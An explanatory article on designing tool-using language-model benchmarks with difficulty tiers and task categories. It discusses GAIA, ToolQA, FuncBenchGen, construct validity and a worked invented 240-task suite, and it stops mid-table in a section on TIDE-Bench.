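# Designing language-model benchmarks that combine tool use and reasoning, with difficulty tiers and task categories

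## What tiers and categories are for

A language-model benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Researchers give it to different models under the same conditions and compare the scores. Some benchmarks cover one skill, such as grade-school arithmetic. Others mix science questions, calculation, plotting and logic puzzles, and let the model use software while it works. Designers of mixed benchmarks usually label every question with a difficulty tier and a category. The tier places the question in one of a few ordered groups, from easier to harder. The category names the kind of question, or the ability the designer wants to test.

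Difficulty tiers and task categories let people split up a benchmark score. Neither is needed to compute the score, but a single percentage over a mixed set of tasks hides most of what people would like to know.

### The parts of a benchmark

A task is one question or assignment. Each task has an answer key, which gives the correct answer or describes what a correct answer must contain. The harness (sometimes called a "scaffold") is the program around the model. It sends the model the task, provides its tools, runs its tool calls and controls when the model stops. A scoring rule turns the model's answer into a mark, often 1 or 0.

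Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses the same parts. UK AISI's *Tutorial* describes each evaluation as a dataset of questions paired with target answers, a "solver" that produces an answer, and a "scorer" that grades it. Groups use the word "task" differently. In Inspect it means all three parts together, while in BIG-bench, a large benchmark from 2022, it means a family of similar questions.

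A tool is anything outside the model that it can call while working on a task, such as a code interpreter or a search engine. For example, a benchmark might ask how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 have digits that add up to 27 (the answer is 55252). A model with a code interpreter can write a program to count them, but a model with no tools has to find a counting argument and carry it out correctly.

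A language model only writes text, so its tool call is a piece of text too. The harness sends the question together with a description of each tool: its name, what it does and what inputs it takes. AISI's example is a tiny Python function that adds two numbers, and Inspect requires its programmer to describe both inputs, since the model has only that description to go by. For the digit task, the model replies with a request to run a program like this one:

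```python
print(sum(1 for n in range(1, 1_000_001)
          if sum(int(d) for d in str(n)) == 27))
```

The harness runs the program, usually in an isolated environment, and adds the output, 55252, to the conversation. The model then either makes another tool call or gives its final answer. If it writes "55,252", the scoring rule must remove the comma before comparing the answer with the key. Longer tasks repeat this cycle of reasoning, tool calls and results many times.

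The limit set on how long the cycle may run affects the score. In one of AISI's examples, a hacking exercise, the harness stops the model after 30 messages and accepts up to three attempts at the answer. The same model would probably score lower if it had only one attempt. This is why Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the score of an agent (a model that works through tools over many steps) as a result of the harness and the model together. Anthropic's engineers also run each task several times, because a model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next.

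### History: MATH, BIG-bench and the first tool suites

One early benchmark with graded difficulty is MATH, a collection of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) sorted the problems into seven subjects and five levels so that they could follow a model's accuracy across both. The levels came from AoPS (Art of Problem Solving), a website for competition mathematics, and they rank difficulty within a subject, from level 1 for the problems people find easiest to level 5 for the hardest. The models of 2021 got between 3.0% and 6.9% of the test problems right. On the easiest level they reached up to 15%, which Hendrycks and colleagues took as a sign that the models had some mathematical knowledge. They also projected that, on the trend of the time, a model would need around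 10^35 parameters to reach 40%, but this forecast proved wrong within a few years.

BIG-bench went for breadth. It had 204 families of questions from 450 authors at 132 institutions, by the count in Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Most researchers ended up using a subset of 23 difficult families, BIG-Bench Hard. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, list eleven skills that a model needs for those 23, among them a grasp of time, space, humour and cause, as well as logic and arithmetic. By early 2025 the best models scored above 90% and developers had stopped quoting the benchmark in their reports. Kazemi and colleagues then wrote a harder replacement for every family. On release, the best general-purpose model averaged 9.8% on the new set and the best reasoning model 44.8%. (They used the harmonic mean, which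 a few very low scores pull down sharply.)

Suites for tool use followed in 2023. For *API-Bank*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built 73 working tools and wrote 314 dialogues in which a model must call them. After interviewing about 500 users, they graded tool use in three steps: calling a tool already in view, searching for the right tool and calling it, and planning a chain of searches and calls. They had started with four conditions but merged two that they found about equally difficult. *ToolQA* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) has eight domains, 13 tools and two tiers. An easy question needs one piece of information from an outside source, such as a flight table. A hard question needs several pieces and an operation on them, such as an average or a comparison. The best success rates were 43.1% on the easy questions and 8.2% on the hard ones, while ChatGPT without tools scored about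 5% and 2%. GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants from the same year, had three levels.

Since then, testing has moved from models that only answer towards agents that act. *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the newer benchmarks by both environment (code, web, operating system, mobile, science, games) and ability (planning, memory, self-reflection, interaction). A category can follow either scheme, but categories will overlap if a designer mixes the two without noticing. Scores have also risen quickly. In the first SWE-bench experiments, where a model must repair real faults in software, the best model fixed 1.96% of them. On SWE-bench Verified, a later version, Anthropic describes a rise from 40% to more than 80% in a single year.

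### What designers hope to learn from the labels

Difficulty tiers are meant to show the level of difficulty at which a model starts to fail. In ToolQA, Zhuang and colleagues ran the same agent method, in which the model alternates written reasoning with tool calls, on two OpenAI models. The GPT-3 model solved 43.1% of the easy questions and 5.1% of the hard ones, while GPT-3.5 solved 36.8% and 8.2%. Across all 1,530 questions, GPT-3 scored higher, by about 25% to 23%, but the tiers show that GPT-3.5 did better on the hard questions. That lead is small, at 63 correct answers to 39 out of 730, and GPT-3 did better in one of the seven domains with hard questions.

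Concluding from this that the second agent copes better with difficulty requires assuming that the questions Zhuang and colleagues marked as hard are also hard for models, and for the intended reason. But Anthropic's engineers warn that when a strong model fails a task on every one of many runs, the task is usually at fault. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a suite of command-line tasks, found a typical fault: one task told the agent to write a script without naming a file path, but the automatic check looked for the script at one particular path. A few tasks like this would make the hardest tier look more difficult than it is.

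Categories are meant to show where a model is strong and where it is weak. On ToolQA's easy questions, the GPT-3 agent scored 90% on a table of coffee prices and 3% on a collection of scientific papers. Zhuang and colleagues generated all 100 of the easy questions about the papers from a single template, filling in different values each time. The 3% may reflect one awkward phrasing or a weak search tool as easily as poor ability in science. Scores by category therefore show a model's strengths and weaknesses only if the tasks in each category are a fair sample of that kind of work.

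Comparing a model's scores across categories requires the categories to be similar in difficulty. MATH's levels are a poor guide to this because they are relative to the subject. A level 3 problem in prealgebra and a level 3 problem in precalculus need not be equally hard, so a gap between a model's scores on the two could come entirely from the difference in difficulty.

Finally, developers repeat a benchmark to find out whether a new model improves on the last one. That comparison assumes that the tasks, the harness, and the model's exposure to the test in training have not changed. Tools make this harder to ensure because a search engine returns different pages next year. Li and colleagues therefore recorded the search results at one moment and built them into the tool. The comparison also assumes that the gain exceeds ordinary variation between runs. Zhuang and colleagues filled one category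 with 100 school mathematics problems that ChatGPT had got wrong, yet ChatGPT got 26 of them right in the main experiment. This could be mistaken for progress, but most likely ChatGPT had been unlucky the first time or the prompt was slightly different.

A benchmark can only show improvement if models have room to score higher. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a measurement network of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to check that a benchmark's range of difficulty suits its intended use, because a test that is too easy or too hard doesn't help compare models. A benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores have bunched together. Ulurmak and Kurban's *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29. A well-made hard tier delays saturation because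 it still separates models after the easy tier has stopped doing so.

### Constructs and construct validity

Researchers cannot observe a model's mathematical ability directly, so they infer it from the model's performance on problems. Psychologists likewise infer personality traits from questionnaires, and they call an attribute measured this way a construct. Construct validity is the extent to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of its construct.

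The broader a category is, the more evidence its designer needs to show that the tasks measure it. NAAIMES's examples of a construct include a model's ability to answer graduate-level science questions and "mathematical reasoning". The first is barely more than a description of the test, so a good set of graduate-level questions provides most of the evidence needed. The second covers proofs, estimates, modelling and much else, so no set of competition problems is enough.

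A label can also be wrong about which skill a question tests. BIG-Bench Hard included questions on geometric shapes, in which the model reads a written drawing instruction and names the figure. Kazemi and colleagues found that whenever the instruction contained exactly three line commands, the answer was "triangle". A model could answer those questions correctly by counting the letters that mark line commands, and its score would still be reported as geometry.

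Kearns objects to the habit of reporting benchmark results as though they were the capability itself. People who want a model to file taxes or teach children care whether it can do mathematics, and a benchmark matters only as evidence of that. Kearns is fairly hopeful that combining the many benchmarks that claim to measure mathematical reasoning should average out the faults of each. Averaging works for independent faults but not for shared ones, such as a common source of exam questions or answers that have leaked into everybody's training data. Psychologists use a more demanding check, in which tests of one construct should agree with each other and agree less with tests of a different one.

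### How benchmark designers handle validity in practice

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, November 2025) is the fullest survey of current practice. Kearns also wrote the thesis above, so the two sources are not independent. The review began with 46,114 papers from 2018 to 2024, drawn from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then screened these against three criteria and kept 522. On a sample of 50 papers that people had also labelled, the model's screening had an F1 score of 84%, a measure that counts both wrongly kept and wrongly dropped papers, so it probably missed some eligible ones. Finally, 29 expert reviewers read the 522 and kept 445.

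Only 16.0% of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Convenience sampling, which means taking tasks from whatever dataset is readily available, was the only sampling method in 12.3% and one of several in another 27.0%. The total is 39.3%, although the review's recommendations mention only the 27.0%. Bean and colleagues illustrate the problem with AIME, an American competition that forbids calculators. Its problem writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark built from AIME problems is a poor guide to how a model handles awkward numbers. This makes AIME an especially poor source for a calculation category in a suite with a code interpreter.

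Reviewers also recorded 363 cases in which a paper gave separate scores for subsets of its tasks, for example by difficulty, and 91 in which it did not. About four in five therefore split their results, but at most one in six reported any measure of uncertainty. Each separate score is based on fewer tasks, so error bars matter more.

These figures are less precise than they look. Two reviewers independently coded a random 46 of the papers, and their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This matters more for judgements, such as whether a definition is contested, than for facts one can look up, such as whether a paper has error bars. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper.

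Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. A designer should define what the benchmark measures, measure only that, build a representative set of tasks, admit the limits of reused data, prepare for leaked answers, compare models with proper statistics, analyse the errors that models make, and justify the claim to validity. Measuring only one thing is hard in a suite with tools, because a wrong answer may come from bad reasoning or from a badly written tool call. Their example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems whose creators gave their own model a calculator so that slips in arithmetic would not count against its reasoning. The calculator was not part of the benchmark, so other people's results could differ just because their set-up did. Bean and colleagues would have let the model answer with an expression that the grading program evaluates.

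Official bodies have since taken up the subject. In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, with guidance on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NAAIMES followed in July and repeats several items from Bean and colleagues' checklist almost word for word.

### An invented suite of 240 tasks

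An invented example suite has 240 tasks, divided into four categories of 60 and three difficulty tiers, with tier 1 the easiest. Its harness gives the model a code interpreter and a search engine. The digit-sum question would be a tier 1 calculation task. Tasks that share a category and a tier form a cell, so the suite has twelve cells.

| Category (invented suite) | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | All tiers |
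|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 30 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| Calculation | 30 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| Plotting | 30 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| Logic | 30 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| All categories | 120 | 80 | 40 | 240 |

The cells shrink as tasks get harder because the budget is limited and hard tasks usually take longest to write and check. As a result, the suite has the fewest tasks where strong models are most likely to differ. In a tier 3 cell, one more correct answer raises the score by ten percentage points.

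The layout also affects what the overall score can hide. Half the tasks are in tier 1, so a model that solves only those gets 50%. Suppose two hypothetical models each solve 144 of the 240 tasks (60%). Model A solves 114 tasks in tier 1, 26 in tier 2 and 4 in tier 3. Model B solves 84, 44 and 16. B looks like a much better choice for someone with hard problems to solve. But B also fails 30% of the tier 1 tasks, which its testers called easy. B may make careless mistakes, or the people who set the tiers may have misjudged which tasks are hard for a model.

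## Setting the difficulty tiers

Designers usually have to choose tiers before any model has tried the tasks, because the tiers determine how many tasks to write and what each will cost. Fitted difficulty comes from results, so until those exist a designer can rely on the task author's judgement, ask how much schooling a task needs, time people solving it, or count the steps and tools in a solution. A program can also generate the tasks, with a setting that makes them harder.

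These methods can rank the same task differently. The digit-sum question from the invented suite would probably seem easy to its author, and it is easy by step count, since one call to the code interpreter solves it. It ranks higher by schooling, because solving it on paper takes inclusion–exclusion, a counting method that many people never learn. Solving time depends on the person, since a programmer needs a couple of minutes and someone working on paper needs far longer. If a generator raised the upper end of the range from a million to a trillion, the simple program would run for more than a week, and the model would have to think of a better one.

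### Judgement, schooling and time

Asking a task's author to set its tier takes little effort, but the author already knows the solution, which makes it hard to see the task as a newcomer would. In *GAIA*, a set of questions for AI assistants, Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) found that a question's ambiguities were rarely obvious to the person who wrote it. Authors probably misjudge difficulty for the same reason. They also differ on what counts as hard, which makes tiers even harder to compare across categories. Having a second person assign tiers without seeing the author's will at least show how often two people disagree.

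Difficulty tiers based on levels of schooling are easy for outsiders to understand. FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, has tiers from undergraduate to research level. The upper tiers are expensive because experts must write and check them. But models and people find different things hard. Mialon and colleagues cite MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, on which GPT-4 scored 86.4% and people without special training scored 34.5%. On GAIA's easiest questions, people scored 93.9% and GPT-4, without tools, scored 9.1%. Expert-level questions also do not stay hard for long. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), frontier models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark built to favour human experts.

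An advantage of human solving time is that it has the same unit in every category. GAIA's annotators took 6.8 minutes on average at Level 1, 10.5 at Level 2 and 17.7 at Level 3. Timing adds little work if people already have to solve the tasks to check the answer key. But solving time reflects tedium as well as difficulty. A person might need an hour to add up a long column of figures that a code interpreter sums at once, but only five minutes to solve a logic puzzle that the model fails. The result also depends on who does the timing and which tools the solvers may use, so the solvers should have the same tools as the model.

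### GAIA's levels by steps and tools

GAIA is the best-known attempt to set tiers by counting. Researchers at Meta, Hugging Face and the AutoGPT project released it in November 2023. It has 466 questions, with 146 at Level 1, 245 at Level 2 and 75 at Level 3. Some come with a file, such as a spreadsheet or an image. Every answer is a number, a few words or a short list, so a program can mark it.

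A Level 1 question asks how many people enrolled in a particular clinical trial, according to a US government website. A Level 3 question starts from a NASA picture of two astronauts. The model has to identify the one who appears smaller, find the group of astronauts he trained with, and give the surname and minutes in space of the member who spent the least time there. Neither question needs special knowledge. Mialon and colleagues wanted questions that people would find simple but perhaps tedious.

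They describe the levels roughly as follows:

- Level 1 questions need no tools, or one tool and no more than five steps.
- Level 2 questions take about five to ten steps and combine different tools.
- Level 3 questions may take any number of steps and any number of tools.

Mialon and colleagues call the counts a proxy because steps and tools have no single definition and most questions can be answered in several ways. They counted the steps and tools that the annotator used when writing the question. They could also override the counts by judgement, so a question with fewer than ten steps could go into Level 3 if it required complicated browsing.

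The clinical-trial question shows how loose this is. Its author recorded eight steps, which is over the limit for Level 1. These included searching for "nih", clicking the top link and scrolling down the page, and a model with a search tool might do most of that in one call. Tools are also hard to count. Annotators listed a spell checker and a "Tetris rules database" as well as a web browser and a Python interpreter.

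The checking was much stricter. Two new annotators answered each of 623 newly written questions without the author's help. A question passed if both gave the author's answer, or if one did and the other had simply made a mistake. Of the questions, 68% passed unchanged, and Mialon and colleagues repaired or removed the rest. The pass rate was 75% at Level 1, 68% at Level 2 and 47% at Level 3. The finished benchmark has 466 questions, so at least 157 of the 623 were left out. Mialon and colleagues estimate that each question took about two hours of annotator time, including checks and repairs.

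GAIA's human score of 92% comes from the same exercise and slightly overstates human accuracy. It covers only the questions that passed, each of which at least one of two annotators answered correctly, so it could not have fallen below 50%. A score of 92% means that one annotator answered incorrectly on about 16% of the valid questions. At Level 3, where the human score was 87.3%, one did so on about a quarter. Human scores fall by less than seven points from Level 1 to Level 3, while the time people need more than doubles, so for people GAIA's levels mostly reflect how long a question takes.

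### Whether the scores support the levels

In 2023, machines scored lower at each higher level. GPT-4 with plugins, which the researchers chose by hand for each question, scored 30.3% on Level 1, 9.7% on Level 2 and 0% on Level 3. GPT-4 without tools scored 9.1%, 2.6% and 0%. AutoGPT, a program that let GPT-4 choose its own tools, scored 14.4%, 0.4% and 0%. Mialon and colleagues argue that this correlation strengthens the validity of the levels.

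On average, GAIA's higher levels have proved harder. AutoGPT and GPT-4 with plugins both scored zero at Level 3. AutoGPT's zero is weak evidence, because it got only about one Level 2 question right, but GPT-4 with plugins would be expected to solve about seven of the 75 Level 3 questions if they were no harder than those at Level 2. *GAIA Benchmark*, a results page from Princeton University, lists 23 agent runs on GAIA's 165 public questions, with models released up to August 2025. In 20 of them, scores fall from each level to the next. The three exceptions are slight. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini, at low reasoning effort, solved 14 of the 26 Level 3 questions (54%) and 44 of the 86 Level 2 questions (51%), so one fewer correct answer at Level 3 would have restored the usual order.

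But a drop in average score from one level to the next doesn't show that steps and tools make the questions hard. Many other labels would produce the same pattern, including one based on how many minutes people took. In GAIA's data, the time people needed rose with the number of steps, but its link with the number of tools was less clear. Ambiguity could also contribute to the drop. More than half of the new Level 3 questions failed the check, and Mialon and colleagues accept that some ambiguity remained afterward. If more of it remained at Level 3, scores there would be lower for a reason unrelated to difficulty.

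The average is also a poor guide to individual questions. Mialon and colleagues note that GPT-4 and other assistants struggled with puzzles, which are often at Level 1. In one, the solver must identify the missing piece of a jumbled Rubik's cube from a list of the pieces already found. It needs no tools and hardly any steps in GAIA's sense, yet GPT-4 got it wrong. Counting actions misses difficulty that lies entirely in the reasoning. This matters most for a suite with a logic category, where hard tasks may need no tools.

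The gap between levels also varies widely from one test to another. In *Agent Behavior as Code* (October 2026), one agent solved 86.8%, 75.6% and 57.7% of the public questions at Levels 1, 2 and 3, a gap of 29 points between Levels 1 and 3. On an augmented set of 378 questions with the same three levels, it solved 62.0%, 58.3% and 57.8%, a gap of four points.

Small samples also make the levels harder to tell apart. In *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026), Qwen3-8B, a small open model, averaged 47.1% at Level 1 and 43.5% at Level 2 over eight runs, a gap smaller than the typical variation between runs (about four points). At Level 3 it averaged 15.6%, with a variation of nine points. In *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), a company's agent solved 15 of the 26 public Level 3 questions. The 95% interval on that score runs from 39% to 75%, which overlaps the interval for Level 2. The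 company had earlier published a higher total, but it used the best of three attempts for Level 1 and a single attempt for Level 2, which makes the gap between levels look wider than it is.

The best result on GAIA's 301 private questions is now above the human score. The top entry on GAIA's official leaderboard, dated 3 June 2026, is from the company CustomGPT.ai and scored 93.36%. In *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026), the company reports correct answers to 91 of 93 questions at Level 1, 146 of 159 at Level 2 and 44 of 49 at Level 3. (The leaderboard lists 87.76% for Level 3, which would be 43 of 49, but only 44 fits the overall score.) The agent used publicly available models, and the company spent about $30,000 on the project, mostly on engineers' time.

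| Who took the test | Questions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2023) | those that passed the check | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4 with plugins (2023) | all 466 | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4, high effort (2025) | 165 public | 71.7% | 67.4% | 42.3% |
| Top leaderboard agent (June 2026) | 301 private | 97.8% | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Agent from the October 2026 paper | 165 public | 86.8% | 75.6% | 57.7% |

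The top agent missed two questions at Level 1 and five at Level 3. With so few errors, GAIA's levels can no longer distinguish the strengths of the best agents, although they still separate weaker ones. GAIA's maintainers have closed the leaderboard for the public questions, which they call "no longer informative".

### OpenSciToolBench and overlapping tool counts

OpenSciToolBench (July 2026) sets difficulty more by the kind of request than by the number of tools. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SciToolAgent-Evo*, describe 900 questions in biology, chemistry and materials science at four levels, which use 1–2, 2–4, 3–6 and 5–10 tools. The ranges overlap, so a question that needs four tools could belong to Level 2 or Level 3. Level 1 questions name the tool or strongly hint at it, and Level 2 questions use a scientific term that implies it. Level 3 questions add several candidate substances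 and constraints. Level 4 questions describe a research goal and leave the plan to the model. Tang and colleagues adapted the scheme from the Cognitive Rigor Matrix, which educators use to judge how demanding a classroom task is.

Tang and colleagues drew small sets of compatible tools from a catalogue of about 500 and had GPT-5.1 write the questions, using a different prompt for each level. Gemini 3.1 Pro then rejected faulty questions, and three people reviewed each one that remained, with students covering Levels 1 to 3 and specialists covering Level 4. The reviewers voted on whether the question was clear, could be answered, used a working chain of tools, and suited its level. They approved 85.7%. The review took five days and cost $1,900, or about two dollars for each question kept, which is far less than paying for the two hours GAIA spent per question. But the reviewers saw the level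 already assigned to each question, and people tend to agree with a label they are shown. Asking them to assign the level themselves would have been a better test.

Scores fall from level to level, but too many things change at once. On GPT-5.4-mini, an agent that alternates reasoning with tool calls answered 71.3%, 54.2%, 25.9% and 19.7% of questions correctly at Levels 1 to 4, while Tang and colleagues' own agent answered 83.5%, 75.3%, 56.3% and 32.9%. Between Level 1 and Level 2, the tool's name disappears, the average chain of tools grows from 1.57 to 2.26, and the form of the answer changes. At Level 1, 253 of the 262 questions are open, while at Level 2, 144 of 238 are multiple choice or true/false. If the multiple-choice questions have four options, blind guessing would get about 1% of Level 1 right, 22% of Level 2, 18% of Level 3 and 14% of Level 4.

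Guessing therefore raises scores at the upper levels and hides part of the drop from Level 1. It may also explain why GPT-5.4-mini, when it answered without writing out any reasoning, scored 21.2% at Level 3 and 21.1% at Level 4, not much better than chance on either. A designer can avoid this by keeping the mix of answer formats the same in every tier.

### Long tasks and hard tasks

Counting steps has a more basic weakness. Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and a single mistake ruins the answer. It then completes a task of *n* steps with probability *p*^*n*.

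| Success per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 97.5% | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Every step in this table is equally hard. The scores of an agent that gets 95% of steps right would still fall from each tier to the next, and a reader would naturally conclude that the top tier needed deeper reasoning. Claude Opus 4's scores on GAIA (72%, 67% and 42%) are fairly close to the first row. The top agent's scores in 2026 look more like the last row, and a small gain in reliability per step is enough to move from the first row to the last. The scores alone can't show whether GAIA's levels differ only in length.

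A short task with one difficult step can score as low as a long task made of easy steps. Twenty steps that each succeed 95% of the time give a score of 36%, and so do four such steps followed by one that succeeds 44% of the time. A harness that checks its work and retries would help a lot with the long task. If the agent catches and repairs half of its errors, its success per step rises from 95% to 97.5%, and its score on the 20 steps rises from 36% to 60%. Retrying does less for a step that the model doesn't know how to do.

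Real agents break all three assumptions because they recover from errors, their steps differ in difficulty, and an early misreading can spoil every later step. Length is also fair to test, since people want assistants that can finish long jobs. But labeling a tier "hard reasoning" is a mistake if its tasks are only longer.

### Turning difficulty up with a generator

FuncBenchGen (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*) generates tool-use tasks and can vary their length and structure separately. It represents each task as a graph in which each node is a function and each arrow carries one function's output to another's input. The model receives starting values, a list of functions and the name of a target value, but not the graph. It has to work out from the descriptions which functions need which outputs, and call them in a workable order.

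The functions have random names, such as func_yep, and every value is a random three-digit number, so a model can't have seen the task in training. If a function gets a wrong input, it returns a random wrong number with no error message, so the mistake passes unnoticed into the next call, as it does with many real tools.

Four settings control the difficulty: the number of calls the solution requires, the depth (the length of the longest chain of calls that depend on one another), the number of connected distractors, and the number of disconnected distractors. Distractors are functions the solution doesn't need. Connected distractors look relevant because they accept values that the solution produces, while disconnected ones share nothing with it.

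Maekawa and colleagues tested seven models, and GPT-5 did best. It solved 72.5% of tasks with 5 required calls, 38.2% with 10 and 15.0% with 20. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 46.5%, 14.4% and 6.0%, and GPT-4.1 scored 12.0%, 2.2% and 0.2%. These models are from 2025, and newer ones would do better, but the drop in scores as required calls increase is still useful for setting tiers.

If GPT-5's tasks differed only in length, doubling the number of calls should square its success rate. This nearly holds from 10 calls to 20, since 38.2% squared is 14.6% and GPT-5 scored 15.0%. From 5 calls to 10, though, squaring 72.5% predicts 53%, and GPT-5 scored only 38.2%. The close match from 10 to 20 is partly luck, because each figure averages over easy and hard graphs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores don't fit the rule over that range.

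Depth gives a cleaner comparison because it changes while the number of calls stays fixed. On tasks requiring 10 calls, GPT-5 solved nearly 90% at depth 1, where nine functions each feed the final one directly, but fewer than 30% at depths 4 to 8. A tier based on step counts would group all of these tasks together. However, GPT-5 did slightly better at depths 8 and 9, where the calls form nearly a single chain with few branches to choose between, than at depths 5 to 7.

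The effect of distractors was less predictable. Connected distractors lowered every model's score, while disconnected ones lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score but raised GPT-5's, compared with no distractors. A setting meant to make tasks harder can therefore make them easier for some models, and designers can learn its effect only by running the models.

Most of the failures came from losing track of values. In about 80% of GPT-5's errors, the model tried to use a value it had not yet obtained. Maekawa and colleagues then changed the functions so that each reply also listed all the values found so far. This gave the model no new information, yet GPT-5's success rate on tasks with five calls and connected distractors rose from 62.5% to 81.3%. Much of the difficulty in those tasks was in tracking values, which a different harness would remove, so a tier fixed by a generator's settings still depends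 on the harness.

Once written, a generator can produce new tasks with little extra work and replace old ones when they leak. But the tasks lack variety. FuncBenchGen has no loops or conditions, its functions do nothing meaningful, and a high score is weak evidence that a model can read a badly written manual. Whether two tiers differ in measured difficulty also depends on the scoring rule. *CLASHarness* (2026) uses a generator to make easy, medium and hard tasks about conflicts between agents that use computers. GPT-6 Astra passed 35.2% of the easy tasks, 28.1% of the medium ones and 18.6% of the hard ones, but its mean scores on the easy and medium tasks, 68.9% and 70.1%, were within the margin of error of each other.

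### Setting tiers in the invented suite

The designers of the invented 240-task suite could combine these methods with little extra work. Before choosing a tier, each task's writer records the fewest tool calls in a worked solution and describes the hardest single step. Two other people solve the task with the same tools as the model, note their time, and choose a tier without seeing the writer's choice. The tier depends on the hardest step, and the designers discuss any task on which the three disagree.

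They then balance length within each tier, so that half of the tasks need three tool calls or fewer and half need more. This gives 60 short and 60 long tasks in tier 1, 40 of each in tier 2 and 20 of each in tier 3. If models later fail the long tier 1 tasks about as often as the short tier 3 tasks, length accounts for much of the difficulty that the tiers were supposed to capture.

The budget should allow for tasks that fail the check. At GAIA's pass rates, and with no repairs, the designers would have to draft about 160 tasks to keep 120 in tier 1, 118 to keep 80 in tier 2 and 85 to keep 40 in tier 3. At two hours each, these 363 drafts for 240 tasks would take about 730 hours, or 480 if every faulty draft could be repaired. Tier 3, the smallest, would need the most spare drafts per task kept, because more than half of its drafts would fail.

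## Writing tasks that test tool use as well as reasoning

The number of tools in a solution roughly indicates how long a task is, but not which skills it requires. A model has to notice that it needs a tool, choose the right one, call it correctly, use the result, and reason soundly throughout. It can fail at any of these, and a benchmark that scores only the final answer gives all these failures the same score of zero.

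### Five ways to fail one task

A model with a code interpreter and a search engine could fail to reach 55252, the correct answer to the invented suite's digit-sum question, in at least five ways.

| Ability | How the model might fail | How to test for it separately |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing that it needs a tool | It guesses a round number without running anything | Compare with a run without tools, and count the calls |
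| Choosing the tool | It searches the web for the answer | Offer only the right tool |
| Calling the tool | It writes a program but never sends it in a form the harness can run | Read the log for failed calls |
| Using the result | The program prints 55252 and the model reports its earlier guess | Compare the answer with the tool's output |
| Reasoning | It counts the numbers divisible by 27, not those whose digits add up to 27 | Have people mark each step |

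A faulty program can also give a correct answer. A common mistake in Python is to write a range that stops at 999,999 instead of 1,000,000. Here the program still prints 55252, because the digits of 1,000,000 add up to 1, so it isn't counted anyway. A task writer who wants to catch this mistake should choose a range whose last number belongs in the count.

### Running the same tasks with and without tools

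The simplest of these tests is to run every task twice, once with tools and once without, and compare the results task by task. For example, a model could attempt the invented suite's 60 calculation tasks both ways.

| Invented suite, calculation | Solved without tools | Failed without tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved with tools | 36 | 9 | 45 |
| Failed with tools | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| Total | 38 | 22 | 60 |

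The model scores 75% with tools and 63% without, but very different results on individual tasks could produce the same two scores. Suppose that, of 60 tasks, it had solved 25 both ways, 20 only with tools, 13 only without and 2 neither way. The totals would still be 45 and 38, but the tools would have helped on 20 tasks and hurt on 13. Designers should therefore keep the result of every task, not only the totals.

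The model solved 36 of the 45 tasks without tools as well, so most of the 75% reflects calculation it can do on its own. With tools, it solved 9 of the 22 tasks it had failed without them (41%), which is a better measure of what the tools add. It also failed 2 of the 38 tasks it had solved without tools.

Luck could explain some of this. Only the 11 tasks whose results changed are evidence of whether the tools helped. If the tools made no difference, each of the 11 would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 9 to 2 would turn up about 6.5% of the time, so the result is only suggestive. The designers can also run the no-tool setting twice and count how many tasks change. The number may be large. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), one model's score on 15 customer-service tasks went from 73% to 87% on a second run.

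The comparison doesn't explain why 13 tasks failed both with and without tools. The model may have called the tool badly, misread the question, or needed a tool that the harness lacks. The comparison also can't show that the tools produced the 9 gains, because the model may not have called any on those tasks, and the only way to check is to read the logs.

The gain also depends on the model. A stronger model that solves 56 of the 60 tasks unaided can gain at most four, however well it uses tools. To keep testing tool use as models improve, the category needs tasks that models can't solve without tools.

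### What tools added in TIDE-Bench

In *TIDE-Bench*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) report the largest comparison of this kind among the newer benchmarks. They ran eight systems with and without tools (a code interpreter and a search engine) on six existing datasets, using 500 questions from each.

| Dataset | Kind of question | Average change with tools (points) | Tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
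| GSM8K | grade-school maths | −3.3 | 0.62 |
| MATH | competition maths | −2.4 | 0.65 |
| Omni-MATH | olympiad maths | −0.6 | 0.64 |
| SimpleQA | short factual questions | +25.9 | 0.96 |
| HotpotQA | facts from several pages | +4.1 | 1.00 |
| SQuAD v2 | questions that may have no answer | −7.4 | 0.44 |

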